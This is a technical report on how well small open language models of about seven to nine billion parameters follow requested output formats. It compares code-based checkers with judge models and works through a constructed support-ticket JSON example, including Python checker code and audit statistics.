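# Output format control in small language models of about seven billion parameters, and how to verify it

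## What it means for a small model to control its output format

Output format control is a language model's ability to answer in the form the user asked for, such as in a table, in fewer than 50 words, or without commas. It matters most when another program reads the answer, because a program looks for each piece of data in a fixed place. Small open models, with roughly seven to nine billion parameters, often give a sensible answer in the wrong form.

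### How a small model produces text

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes tokens as common sequences of characters. A frequent word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

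In ordinary generation, the model does not go back to fix earlier tokens, and nothing guarantees that it will close a bracket it has opened. Software can block every token that would break a given grammar, a technique called constrained decoding. Without it, the format of an answer depends on the same probabilities as its wording.

The model computes those probabilities using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict very large amounts of general text. They then post-train it on smaller sets of instructions and preferred answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. If the developer publishes the final parameters, also called weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

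### What seven billion parameters means in practice

"7B" is a rounded label. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) lists Mistral-7B at 7.2 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-7B at 7.6 billion, and people usually put Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in the same class. People use "small" even more loosely. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, apply it to models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, while many writers on phone software stop at 3 billion. In this report, "small" means seven to nine billion parameters. Evidence from a model a tenth of that size may not apply, so the exact size matters whenever a study used a smaller model.

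All of a model's parameters have to be in working memory while it runs, so their total size gives an easy estimate of the hardware requirement. The size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each, 7 GB at 8 bits, and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

*Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) compares such figures with the memory of current devices: 8 GB in the basic iPhone 17 and many laptop graphics cards, and 16 to 32 GB in a MacBook Air. A 7B model is therefore too big for an 8 GB graphics card at 16 bits, but it barely fits at 8 bits and fits easily at 4.

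Models run on home computers are usually quantized, which means their parameters are stored with fewer bits. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) selected eighteen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters from the library of Ollama, a tool for running models locally, favoring those that need at most 8 GiB. The library typically supplies such models at 4 or 8 bits per parameter. The rounding adds a small error to each parameter and can lower the quality of the output. Anyone who reads that a model keeps its format well should therefore check whether the tests used the version they intend to run.

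The model also needs memory beyond its weights, and the amount grows with the length of the prompt and the answer. Google estimates that Gemma 4 E4B needs 17.9 GB at 16 bits, 8.9 GB at 8 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits, not counting the extra memory for long texts. The "4B" in the name counts only "effective" parameters. The model also has large lookup tables that must be in memory, so it takes up about as much memory as a model with seven or eight billion parameters.

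People accept these limits for cost, privacy and speed. A frontier model, one of the most capable commercial systems, costs 50 US dollars per million output tokens according to *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running models locally, whereas a local model has no price per token. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves. One member calculated that eight billion tokens cost 20 dollars in electricity at home and 400 dollars from the cheapest online provider. But another estimated that new Apple hardware would have to run at its absolute limit for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. Unannounced changes to an online model had also broken one member's workflows, whereas a downloaded model does not change unless its user replaces it.

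Privacy matters more in medicine because clinical notes contain protected health information. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) describes the institutional reviews, contracts and regulations that govern any use of an outside cloud service. A model running on the clinic's own machine keeps the notes on site, but *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cautions that logs, poorly secured disks and telemetry can still expose them.

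The same study estimates that a model with 3 billion parameters takes about 45 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card to extract one fact from a text, assuming an answer of about five tokens. Longer answers take more time, and so do models that write out their reasoning first, as several recent small models do by default.

### Format, content and what a program can verify

The format of an answer is its form, and its content is what it tells the reader. An answer can get one right and the other wrong. *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether responses follow the requested format. It explicitly leaves out hallucinations, meaning invented facts.

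Instructions also differ in whether a program can check that an answer complies. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, use the term "verifiable instructions" for those that a simple, deterministic program can mark as followed or not. Examples include "at most 20 words" and "valid JSON" (JSON is a plain-text notation for data that most programming languages can read). "A friendly tone" does not qualify, because two careful readers may disagree about the same reply. Even a word limit requires a decision beforehand, such as whether "follow-up" is one word or two, but after that the program gives the same result every time.

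Whether a requirement concerns format is a separate question from whether a program can verify it. "Lay the answer out clearly" is a request about form, but checking it takes judgement. A program can check whether an answer contains the right order number, which is a matter of content, if someone has recorded the correct number.

Zhou and colleagues turned their idea into a benchmark called IFEval, which has 25 types of verifiable instruction. The main kinds of format constraint are listed below, with one example each.

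| Kind | Example | What a program examines |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The entire answer is a JSON object | Whether a JSON parser accepts the text |
| Length | At most 20 words | The word count |
| Keywords | The word "refund" appears at least twice | The number of matches |
| Punctuation | No commas | Whether the text contains a comma |
| Case | Lowercase letters only | Whether the text contains a capital |
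| Language | The entire answer is in Spanish | The estimate of a language detector |
| Start and end phrases | The answer ends with "Kind regards, the support team" | The last characters of the text |

Every check except the one for language involves only counting, matching or parsing. The language detector makes an estimate, which can be wrong when an answer is very short or mixes languages.

Researchers do not agree on how to sort these constraints. *MulDimIF* (2025) has four categories (content, format, language and length) and puts keywords and punctuation under content. Wang and colleagues use six, including number formats (such as how to write a time) and grammatical limits (such as "use the active voice"). Another of their categories restricts the topic of the answer, which is not strictly format. Two benchmarks for format following may therefore measure different things.

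### A constructed example: the support ticket

The following example is invented. A shop feeds each customer email to a small model, and the shop's ticket system stores whatever comes back. One email reads:

> Hello, my desk lamp (order 48213) arrived today with a broken shade. I need it for a photo shoot on Friday. Can you send a replacement before then?

The instruction asks for a JSON object with exactly three keys, and no text outside the object. The key `summary` holds at most 20 words, `priority` is `low`, `medium` or `high`, and `order_id` is an integer. The shop also has a rule about content: a ticket is `high` if the customer names a deadline. This answer complies:

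```json
{
  "summary": "Desk lamp arrived with a broken shade; customer needs a replacement before Friday.",
  "priority": "high",
  "order_id": 48213
}
```

A small model can miss this target in several ways. It may put the object inside a markdown fence, the three backticks that mark off a block of code in markdown, a simple notation for formatting text:

````text
```json
{
  "summary": "Desk lamp arrived with a broken shade; customer needs a replacement before Friday.",
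  "priority": "high",
  "order_id": 48213
}
```
````

Every value is correct, but the ticket system receives none of them because a JSON parser stops at the first backtick of the code fence. Someone testing the model in a chat window can easily miss the fault, since many chat programs display the fence as a grey box. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) describes the same fault in Gemma 2 9B, which solved maths problems correctly but wrapped the answers in a code fence.

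The next answer differs from the compliant one by two quotation marks:

```json
{
  "summary": "Desk lamp arrived with a broken shade; customer needs a replacement before Friday.",
  "priority": "high",
  "order_id": "48213"
}
```

This parses, but in JSON the quotation marks make the number a string (a piece of text). A strict database will reject the record. A program that doesn't check types may accept it and then fail to find the order, because in many programming languages the text "48213" and the number 48213 are not equal.

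In a third answer the model writes too much:

```json
{
  "summary": "The customer ordered a desk lamp that arrived today with a broken shade and would like us to send a replacement before a photo shoot on Friday.",
  "priority": "high",
  "order_id": 48213
}
```

The summary has 27 words. The answer still has schema validity, meaning it parses and has the required fields with the required types, so only a word count reveals the fault. The harm depends on the shop. For example, if the ticket list cuts off long summaries, the staff will never see the word "Friday".

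The last answer meets every format constraint in the instruction:

```json
{
  "summary": "Desk lamp arrived with a broken shade; customer needs a replacement before Friday.",
  "priority": "low",
  "order_id": 48213
}
```

The customer named a deadline, so the priority should be `high`, not `low`. The answer fails on content accuracy, and a format check won't find the error because `low` is a permitted value. The ticket goes to the bottom of the queue, perhaps until after the photo shoot. This is arguably worse than the markdown fence, which causes an error that the shop's software can catch.

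### When software is the reader

A human reader would have coped with the first three faulty answers and barely noticed the faults, but software can't tolerate such faults unless a programmer has written it to do so. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) defines structured output as output that follows a predefined schema so that programs can reliably parse and use it. Structured output is most needed in agents, systems in which a model calls search engines, databases or other tools, because every call is a piece of structured text. Sharma and Mehta argue that in such systems following the format often matters more than good prose.

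*Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes an Android word-guessing game built around two models well below seven billion parameters, Qwen3 0.6B and Gemma 4 E2B (about 2.6 billion by Oliveira's count). In the original design, the model generated a whole puzzle as JSON, with a word, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints. Models of this size wrapped the JSON in code fences, translated its keys into the game's language, stopped partway through, or returned valid JSON with wrong values. After five days of work, the model only wrote three short hints about a word from a prepared list, and the game had a fallback in case that failed.

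Some format problems start with programmers who don't request structured output. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine poor practices in software that relies on language models, including "No Structured Output", for which it cites about sixty sources, mostly documentation, blogs and code repositories. But requesting structure only helps if the model complies. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for the advantages of learning to code, with the entire output in JSON, it returned an ordinary numbered list.

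That reply is typical of a problem described in a 2025 paper. Open models of about seven billion parameters followed general instructions acceptably but struggled with precise formats such as JSON. The paper's own tests confirmed this, and the weakness held back applications that depend on format. Earlier research had mostly measured general instruction following, often with a large commercial model as the judge, and had done little to improve how well small models follow formats.

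## Checking format with code or with a judge model

To measure how often a small model breaks its format, a tester has to mark hundreds or thousands of answers, which takes too long by hand. The tester can instead write a checker, a short program that decides whether an answer meets a constraint, or ask a second language model, called a judge model, to decide.

### How the two methods work

A checker receives the answer as text and returns "met" or "broken". For "at most 20 words", it splits the text at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the total with 20. The check is repeatable and takes almost no compute, but somebody has to write a function for every kind of constraint. Wang and colleagues reduced this work by using templates with blanks. Their template "Respond in ... language" takes any of five languages, and one function checks them all. About 60 templates cover their whole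 dataset.

A judge model receives a prompt containing the original instruction, the answer and a question, such as "Does the summary have at most 20 words?" It replies with a yes or no, or with a score that has a pass mark, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as a pass. Adding a constraint requires no programming, and a judge can be given any requirement that fits in a sentence, including "a friendly tone".

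However, a program has to read the judge's verdict, so the judge's output must also follow a format. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON object somewhere in their output, but only a few consistently returned the object and nothing else. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large commercial model, sometimes left out the closing brackets. A tester who uses a judge therefore needs a parser that ignores text around the verdict and a rule for handling verdicts the parser can't read.

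### A comparison on 200 answers

Wang and colleagues had two OpenAI models and their own Python functions mark the same 200 answers, and compared the results with human labels.

| Method | Agreement with human labels | Time for 200 answers | Cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 99.5 seconds | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 205.1 seconds | 2.38 |
| Python functions | 100% | 0.5 seconds | 0 |

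GPT-4o-mini did only slightly better than chance, since a coin toss would match the labels about half the time. The differences in time and cost grow with the size of the test. The same paper uses 7,000 test samples for each level of difficulty. At the rates in the table, marking that many answers would take GPT-4o two hours and cost $83, while the functions would take 18 seconds. The zero in the last column excludes the cost of the programmer's time, which may be the largest cost if a test has many kinds of constraint and few answers.

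The researchers also gave each judge the same question and answer 50 times at each of several temperatures (a higher temperature gives chance more influence over a model's choice of each token). The inconsistency rate is apparently the share of answers that received both verdicts across the 50 runs. At a temperature of 0.1, it was 25% for GPT-4o and 33% for GPT-4o-mini. At 1.0, it was 48% and 52%. The lowest rate in the test was 24%, for GPT-4o at 0.3. A small model's score can therefore change from one test to the next even if its answers stay the same.

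Taking a majority vote over several verdicts only removes errors that vary from run to run. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a judge's ranking of several answers matched the human ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Using five votes instead of one took five times the computation and raised the open model GLM-4.6 from 0.42 to 0.48, but Qwen3-32B only from 0.29 to 0.30.

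The Python functions' perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a person who labels an answer to "fewer than 50 words" also counts the words, and so applies the same definition as the function. The score shows that people read the constraints as the programmers did and that the functions had no common bugs, but it can't rule out rare ones. A checker that is wrong about one answer in a hundred would still make no mistakes on 200 answers about 13% of the time. In *CCTU* (2026), a model-written checker for markdown wrongly required a heading, a list and emphasis all at once, until human reviewers relaxed it.

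The low scores of the judges don't have this problem, but both judges date from 2024.

### Judges of 2025 and 2026

*IF-RewardBench* tests newer judges on 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Human annotators marked each constraint as met or broken, except where an existing script could do so. The table gives F1 scores. The score for "broken" combines the share of the judge's "broken" verdicts that are right with the share of broken constraints it finds. The score for "met" is calculated the same way, and a perfect score is 1.

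| Judge | F1 for met constraints | F1 for broken constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The first column is misleading on its own. The answers met about three quarters of the constraints, so a judge that always replied "met" would score roughly 0.85 in the first column and zero in the second. None of the three small models beats that score in the first column, and they are poor at finding broken constraints. A tester shouldn't use a model of this size to judge its own answers or those of other models of similar size.

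The larger judges probably do better on format than the table suggests, because the benchmark also includes constraints on style and on the situation described in the prompt, which even human annotators disagree about. Wen and colleagues found that judges generally did better on constraints on numbers and format. Judges also ranked answers more accurately when they marked each constraint separately than when they compared whole answers.

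*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, is closer to format checking because it covers only objective constraints. It uses human labels for 5,350 constraints, of which 1,843 were broken, to compare three methods: a judge model alone, a program that the judge model wrote to check the whole answer, and a judge model that could write and run small programs before giving its verdict. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the judge alone was right 92.3% of the time, the model-written program 86.0% and the judge that could run programs 93.5%. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, the three methods ranked the same way, at 82.0%, 79.9% and 88.1% respectively.

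Here code did worse than the judge, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. The results differ because of the constraints and who wrote the code. Many of these constraints apply to only one part of an answer. To check "10 titles, each containing 8 words", a program first has to find the titles, which one answer may put in bold and another may number. A judge recognises a title in either form but may miscount its words. The advantage of code therefore depends on a person having written and tested the function, and on the program being able to find the text the constraint applies to.

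An accuracy of 92% may still be too low for a judge model. If a small model breaks its format in 50 of 1,000 answers, a judge with that accuracy would misjudge about 80 of the 1,000, which is more than the number of actual faults. The judge has to be more accurate as the small model improves and makes fewer format errors.

Whether a judge model wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers also matters, and this can change with the prompt. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) judge 820 answers. It accepted 347 of the 429 answers that broke at least one constraint, and rejected only 2 of the 391 that complied. It tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. The researchers then used software to optimise the prompt, and the new prompt made the judge list the constraints and go through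 them step by step. With this prompt, it accepted only 41 of the faulty answers but rejected 173 of the good ones.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found the same over-strictness in a stronger judge. To learn whether badly formatted outputs had distorted their main experiment, they had GPT-5-Pro check 200 outputs for format alone. It flagged 37 as faulty. They then reviewed ten of the flagged outputs and ten that had passed, and found that all twenty followed the instructions. Their prompt had told the judge to mark an output as faulty if it was uncertain, which probably explains most of the false alarms. Without the manual review, they might have reported a failure rate of 18% when the true rate was perhaps close to zero. The review can't show whether GPT-5-Pro would catch a real violation, because none of the twenty outputs contained one.

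A judge model did much better in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (August 2026), agreeing with the code on all 300 sampled checks. The figures of 59% and 70% therefore no longer describe what judges can do, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better than any judge discussed here. But a tester can't assume that a particular judge and prompt will perform as well as the best ones. And for a word limit or a forbidden comma, a function of a few lines would be as accurate as a perfect judge, and cheaper.

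### Requirements that code cannot decide

Some requirements besides tone also need a judge model. No short program can tell whether a reply answers the question or covers as much as the user asked for, although a programmer or a model can write one that appears to. When Su and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write checkers, it sometimes tested the topic of a text by searching for a keyword such as "education". That check would reject an article about schools that never uses the word and accept an article on another subject that mentions it in passing.

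Benchmarks that include such requirements therefore combine code with a judge. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used rules for closed-ended tasks and GPT-4 for open-ended ones. One of its open-ended instructions is to explain in a table why the moon is visible during the day, with at most 20 words per explanation. Because the task was open-ended, GPT-4 also had to judge the word limit, although a program could have counted the words.

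On 100 sampled cases, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human experts 88% of the time, while agreement among the experts was 85%. The full prompt showed how the instruction had grown, one constraint at a time, and without that history GPT-4's agreement with the experts fell to 79%. Rating quality is evidently a poor substitute for checking constraints, since agreement fell to 67% with a standard prompt that asked for a mark out of ten for overall quality and counted anything above five as a pass.

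Later designs assign each constraint separately to code or a judge model. Su and colleagues' system splits an instruction into its constraints, writes code to check those that involve counting or matching, and asks a judge model about tone and topic. With GPT-4.1, this raised the F1 score for recognising compliant answers from 69% to 95%. A version that split the instruction but left every constraint to the judge reached 84%, so splitting alone produced more than half of the gain.

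This system wrongly accepted 23 answers because GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the checker, and the altered text complied. An ordinary program should pass the answer to the checker, so that no model retypes it. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the system did worse than a plain judge (37% against 67%), mainly because the model misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 instructions. A tester with a fixed list of requirements can avoid this by classifying them by hand once.

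Goldstein and colleagues do this sorting in advance in LIFT-Bench, a benchmark of 784 document-writing tasks. Programs check the headings, language, letter case, and counts of emojis and specified words. A judge, Gemma 4 31B, decides whether a section has the required content and whether its tables, lists and code examples do what the task asks. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) similarly uses a judge only for constraints on meaning and for business and legal requirements. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, was the weaker of the two judges Wang and colleagues compared, which is a reason for caution about the results that depend on it.

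A judge model can be unreliable even when it is the only way to check a constraint. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge, Gemma, with human labels on 305 constraints, of which 78 were broken. Gemma accepted 68 of those 78 when it was given the whole document, and 45 when it was given only the passage that the constraint applied to. Showing it less text helped, but it still missed more than half of the failures. It's therefore best to report the results from code and from the judge separately, since a combined score doesn't show how much of it depends on the judge.

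### Choosing a method for the support ticket

Code should decide a requirement whenever the tester can write a definition that settles nearly every case. Some requirements depend on meaning but still have one right answer. For these, a person can record the right answer for each test email, and code can compare the model's answer with it. That leaves a judge for requirements that many different answers could satisfy. Applied to the shop's ticket, the rule gives the following:

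| Requirement | Method | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No text outside the JSON object | Code | Parse the whole answer, without removing anything first |
| Exactly three keys | Code | Compare the keys with the list |
| Summary of at most 20 words | Code | Count the words, after deciding how to treat hyphens |
| Priority is `low`, `medium` or `high` | Code | Compare the value with the list |
| Order number is an integer | Code | Check the type of the value |
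| Order number is the right one | Code and a recorded answer | Compare it with the number a person noted |
| Priority is `high` if the customer names a deadline | Code and a recorded answer | Compare it with the priority a person chose |
| Summary reports the email correctly | Judge | Show only the email and the summary, and ask one question |

The deadline rule is hard to program because the customer with the broken lamp never writes "deadline", and a search for weekdays would also flag "I bought it on Friday". A person might take an hour or two to label 200 test emails with the right priority, and the shop can reuse those labels for every model it tries. New emails won't have labels, so the shop could ask a judge model whether the customer names a deadline, or have a member of staff check a sample.

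The shop should test the summary judge before relying on it. A person should label a sample of summaries as good or bad. The sample should include plenty of bad ones, made if necessary by putting errors into good summaries, such as changing the product or removing the date. The shop should then count separately how many bad summaries the judge accepts and how many good ones it rejects. If 95 of 100 summaries in the sample are good, a judge that approves everything will be 95% accurate without catching a single bad one.

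## Writing a format checker and finding its errors

A format checker may be only a few lines long, but a mistake in it distorts every score it produces. The checker can reject an answer that complies (a false negative) or accept one that doesn't (a false positive). Both kinds of error have occurred in format benchmarks.

### How IFEval marks an answer

The 25 instruction types in IFEval fall into nine groups. Six types concern visible formatting, such as bullet points or a title. Four concern length, four concern keywords and three concern letter case. The other eight cover added content (such as a postscript), combined tasks, start and end phrases, language and punctuation. The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with at least one instruction.

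For the strict verdict, a function checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Zhou and colleagues found that this causes false negatives. For example, a model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold. The check then fails because of the markdown asterisks, although a person would accept the answer.

They therefore added a loose verdict, which uses three clean-ups: deleting the asterisks, deleting the first line (which may be "Sure, here it is:"), and deleting the last line (perhaps "Hope it helps."). A program applies every combination of these, including none, which gives eight versions of the answer. If any version passes, the instruction counts as followed.

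This produces false positives, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the limit is 50 words and an answer has 58, ten of them in the first line. The version without that line has 48 words, so the answer passes. Different instructions can also pass on different versions. Suppose a prompt requires at least 50 words and no commas, and the answer has 55 words, with its only comma in a ten-word first line. The whole answer is long enough, and the version without the first line has no comma, so both instructions count as followed under the loose verdict, although no single version satisfies both.

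The same method would accept the support ticket in a markdown fence, because deleting the first and last lines leaves the bare JSON object. The shop's software doesn't delete any lines, so it would reject that ticket. A programmer who copies the method should also discard empty versions. Deleting the only line of a one-line answer leaves an empty text, which would pass a check that forbids commas or capitals or sets a maximum word count.

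IFEval reports four scores, so an "IFEval score" without further details could be any of them. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts with every instruction followed, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions followed. Each has a strict and a loose form. In the original 2023 tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% (strict) and 79.3% (loose) at prompt level, and 83.6% (strict) and 85.4% (loose) at instruction level.

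The gap between strict and loose scores can be much larger. In *CAPITU*, Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026) tested models on 59 types of instruction in Brazilian Portuguese. At prompt level, Qwen3-8B scored 81.5% (strict) and 85.0% (loose), while Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, scored 73.5% and 84.0%. On 13 prompts that required a particular first word, the Claude model put a markdown heading above its text. A large gap suggests that many failures come from such additions, which software may be able to remove. Users whose software doesn't remove them should still rely on the strict score.

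### From templates to general rules

Zhou and colleagues edited IFEval's prompts by hand, one at a time. Wang and colleagues instead built their dataset, VFF, from fill-in-the-blank templates that can produce more than two million prompts. For example, the maximum-length template allows a limit of 30, 50 or 100 words, and its Python function compares the word count with the chosen limit. A program attaches one to three constraints to a question from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 questions.

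The answer has to meet every constraint. If F₁(y), F₂(y) and F₃(y) are the verdicts on an answer y, each either 1 or 0, the joint verdict is their product:

I(y) = F₁(y) × F₂(y) × F₃(y)

Multiplying the constraint scores sets a strict standard, because a single 0 makes the product 0. A model that meets each of three constraints 80% of the time, independently of the others, passes only 51% of the prompts.

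The functions don't check whether the answer does what the question asks. One prompt in the paper asks for five job interview questions in exactly six paragraphs and 50 to 110 words, with every sentence starting with the letter A. The answer the paper presents as successful meets all three format constraints but contains only four questions.

VFF still needs a new function for each new kind of constraint. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *LexInstructEval*, replaced the separate functions with a small grammar. Every rule consists of a procedure, which picks out a piece of text or counts something, a relation and a value. These constructed examples show the idea:

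| Requirement | Procedure | Relation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer has at most 20 words | Count the words in the answer | is at most | 20 |
| The second paragraph ends with a sentence starting with "However" | Take paragraph 2, then its last sentence | starts with | "However" |
| No bullet point mentions a refund | Take every bullet point | does not contain | "refund" |

One program can check all such rules. It starts with the whole answer, narrows it down step by step, then makes the comparison. Relations such as "more than" work only with counts, which prevents meaningless rules such as "the first sentence is greater than 5".

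If a rule applies to several pieces of text, every piece must pass. A checker that follows ordinary logic will pass an answer with no bullet points on any rule about "every bullet point", so the programmer should add a rule that sets a minimum number of bullet points.

### A checker for the support ticket

The shop's instruction never changes, so one function is enough:

```python
import json

KEYS = {"summary", "priority", "order_id"}
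PRIORITIES = {"low", "medium", "high"}

def check_ticket(answer):
    try:
        ticket = json.loads(answer)
    except ValueError:
        return ["not valid JSON"]
    if not isinstance(ticket, dict) or set(ticket) != KEYS:
        return ["not an object with exactly the three keys"]

    broken = []
    if not isinstance(ticket["summary"], str):
        broken.append("summary is not text")
    elif len(ticket["summary"].split()) > 20:
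        broken.append("summary has more than 20 words")
    if ticket["priority"] not in PRIORITIES:
        broken.append("priority is not an allowed value")
    if not isinstance(ticket["order_id"], int):
        broken.append("order_id is not an integer")
    return broken
```

The function parses the answer, compares its keys with the expected three, and then tests the values. It returns a list of broken constraints, and an empty list means that the answer passes. The five sample answers give these results:

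| Sample answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Compliant ticket | Empty list |
| Ticket inside a markdown fence | "not valid JSON" |
| Order number in quotation marks | "order_id is not an integer" |
| Summary of 27 words | "summary has more than 20 words" |
| Priority `low` despite the deadline | Empty list |

All five verdicts on the format are right. The last ticket passes because its fault is in the content.

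### Decisions hidden in the code

The programmer has also settled several questions the instruction leaves open, such as what counts as a word. Three reasonable methods give different word counts for the sentence "Dr. Lee wants a follow-up - the $3.50 bulb broke."

| Method | Word count |
|---|---|
| Split at the spaces, as Wang and colleagues do | 10 |
| Delete the punctuation, then split at the spaces, as Bonás and colleagues do | 9 |
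| Count unbroken runs of letters and digits | 11 |

The first method counts the free-standing dash as a word, and the last one counts "follow-up" and "3.50" as two words each. The difference only matters near the word limit, but models often write close to it.

Sentences are harder to count. A program that splits the text at every full stop counts three sentences in the same example, because "Dr." and "$3.50" contain full stops. Checking a sentence limit therefore requires either a splitter with rules for abbreviations and decimals or a tester who accepts some errors.

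A definition can also fail completely in another language. VFF's answer languages include Japanese and Chinese, which normally have no spaces between words. If a prompt combined one of these languages with the word limit, the function would count a long paragraph as at most a few words and accept it.

Another decision is whether to accept output wrapped in a markdown fence. The ticket checker rejects it, and so does VFF's function for JSON, which passes the whole output to a parser. But VFF's function accepts the answer `42`, because a number on its own is valid JSON. The ticket checker rejects `42` because it requires an object.

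A checker can also make errors by reading too little or too much of the output. Some checkers parse only the text from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, so they accept any amount of chat around the object, even though the shop's instruction forbids it. If a model writes out its reasoning first and the checker receives that along with the answer, it rejects every ticket, however good the final object is.

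The checker should parse answers the same way as the software that will use them. The simplest way to ensure this is to have both call the same parsing function. If the shop later decides to strip code fences, the checker will strip them too.

### Testing the checker with near misses

The five sample answers aren't a sufficient test, because the function was written with those faults in mind. A better test includes near misses, which are answers that barely meet or barely break a constraint. Each row below changes one thing in the compliant ticket.

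| Change | Right verdict | Function's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line after the closing brace | Pass | Pass |
| "Here is the ticket:" before the object | Fail | Fail |
| Fourth key, `customer` | Fail | Fail |
| Summary of exactly 20 words | Pass | Pass |
| Summary of exactly 21 words | Fail | Fail |
| Summary of 20 words and a free-standing dash | Pass | Fail |
| Priority `High`, with a capital | Fail | Fail |
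| Priority `["high"]`, which is a list | Fail | Crash |
| Order number `true` | Fail | Pass |
| Key `priority` twice, first `low` and then `high` | Fail | Pass |

The function gets four of the ten wrong. It counts the dash as a word. It crashes on the list because Python can't look up a list in a set, so one such answer could stop a test of a thousand answers. It accepts `true` because Python treats true and false as kinds of integer. It misses the repeated key because Python's JSON parser keeps only the last value without reporting a problem.

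These definitions fix all four:

```python
PRIORITIES = ["low", "medium", "high"]

def unique_keys(pairs):
    if len(dict(pairs)) < len(pairs):
        raise ValueError("repeated key")
    return dict(pairs)

def count_words(text):
    return sum(any(c.isalnum() for c in piece) for piece in text.split())
```

In the main function, the parsing call becomes `json.loads(answer, object_pairs_hook=unique_keys)`, the length test uses `count_words(ticket["summary"])`, and the last condition becomes `type(ticket["order_id"]) is not int`. The programmer should keep the test answers and rerun the checker on them after every change.

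An empty summary still passes because it has fewer than 20 words and the instruction sets no minimum. If the shop wants a minimum, it should add one to both the instruction and the checker, so that the model isn't tested on a requirement it wasn't given.

A set of test answers can have gaps too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a suite of software tests that caught fifteen of sixteen deliberately faulty programs. The suite missed a program that sorted a list it should have left alone, because the list in the test was already sorted. The researchers also traced each check to a sentence in the task's specification, to find any that required something the task didn't. The shop can do the same with its instruction in a few minutes.

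### What a blind audit can establish

A programmer writes test answers only for faults that come to mind, but an audit of real model answers can reveal others. In the audit, a person marks a sample of answers without seeing the checker's verdicts, then compares the marks with the verdicts.

Bonás and colleagues audited their Portuguese benchmark by having an annotator review a sample of 100 verdicts on answers from six models. The sample contained 47 rejections and 53 acceptances. The annotator agreed with the checker in 92 cases. The other eight were false negatives, in which the checker rejected an answer that the annotator accepted.

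Five of the eight errors came from the check for bullet lists, which required a minimum number of items that the prompt didn't mention. Comparing each check with the wording of the prompt would have exposed this fault. In two other cases, the check for "no first-person pronouns" rejected the word "nos", which can be a pronoun but in those sentences meant "in the". In the last case, the answer had enough linking words, but the checker's word list didn't include all of them.

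The audit found no errors in 53 acceptances, which is not enough to fully support the researchers' conclusion that the checker's acceptances are reliable and that the models' true scores are at least as high as the reported ones. If a share p of all acceptances were wrong, a random sample of 53 would contain no error with probability (1 − p)⁵³. This probability is 5% when p is about 0.055, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the checker could be wrong in up to about 5.5% of its acceptances. The rule of three, a quick approximation that divides 3 by the sample size, gives 5.7%.

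Wrong acceptances that the audit missed could affect the scores more than the errors it found. The annotator overturned 8 of the 47 rejections, or 17%. The six models failed about 8% of single instructions, so correcting these false negatives would raise their instruction-level accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. But if 5.5% of the acceptances were wrong, the reported accuracy would be about 5 points too high. The audit therefore doesn't prove that the true scores are higher than the reported ones, though they may well be.

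To bring the upper bound down to 1%, an auditor would have to check about 300 acceptances without finding an error. The shop's tickets are short, so at ten seconds each this would take 50 minutes. The auditor should sample acceptances and rejections separately. If 95% of the tickets pass, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five rejections, too few to estimate how often rejections are wrong.

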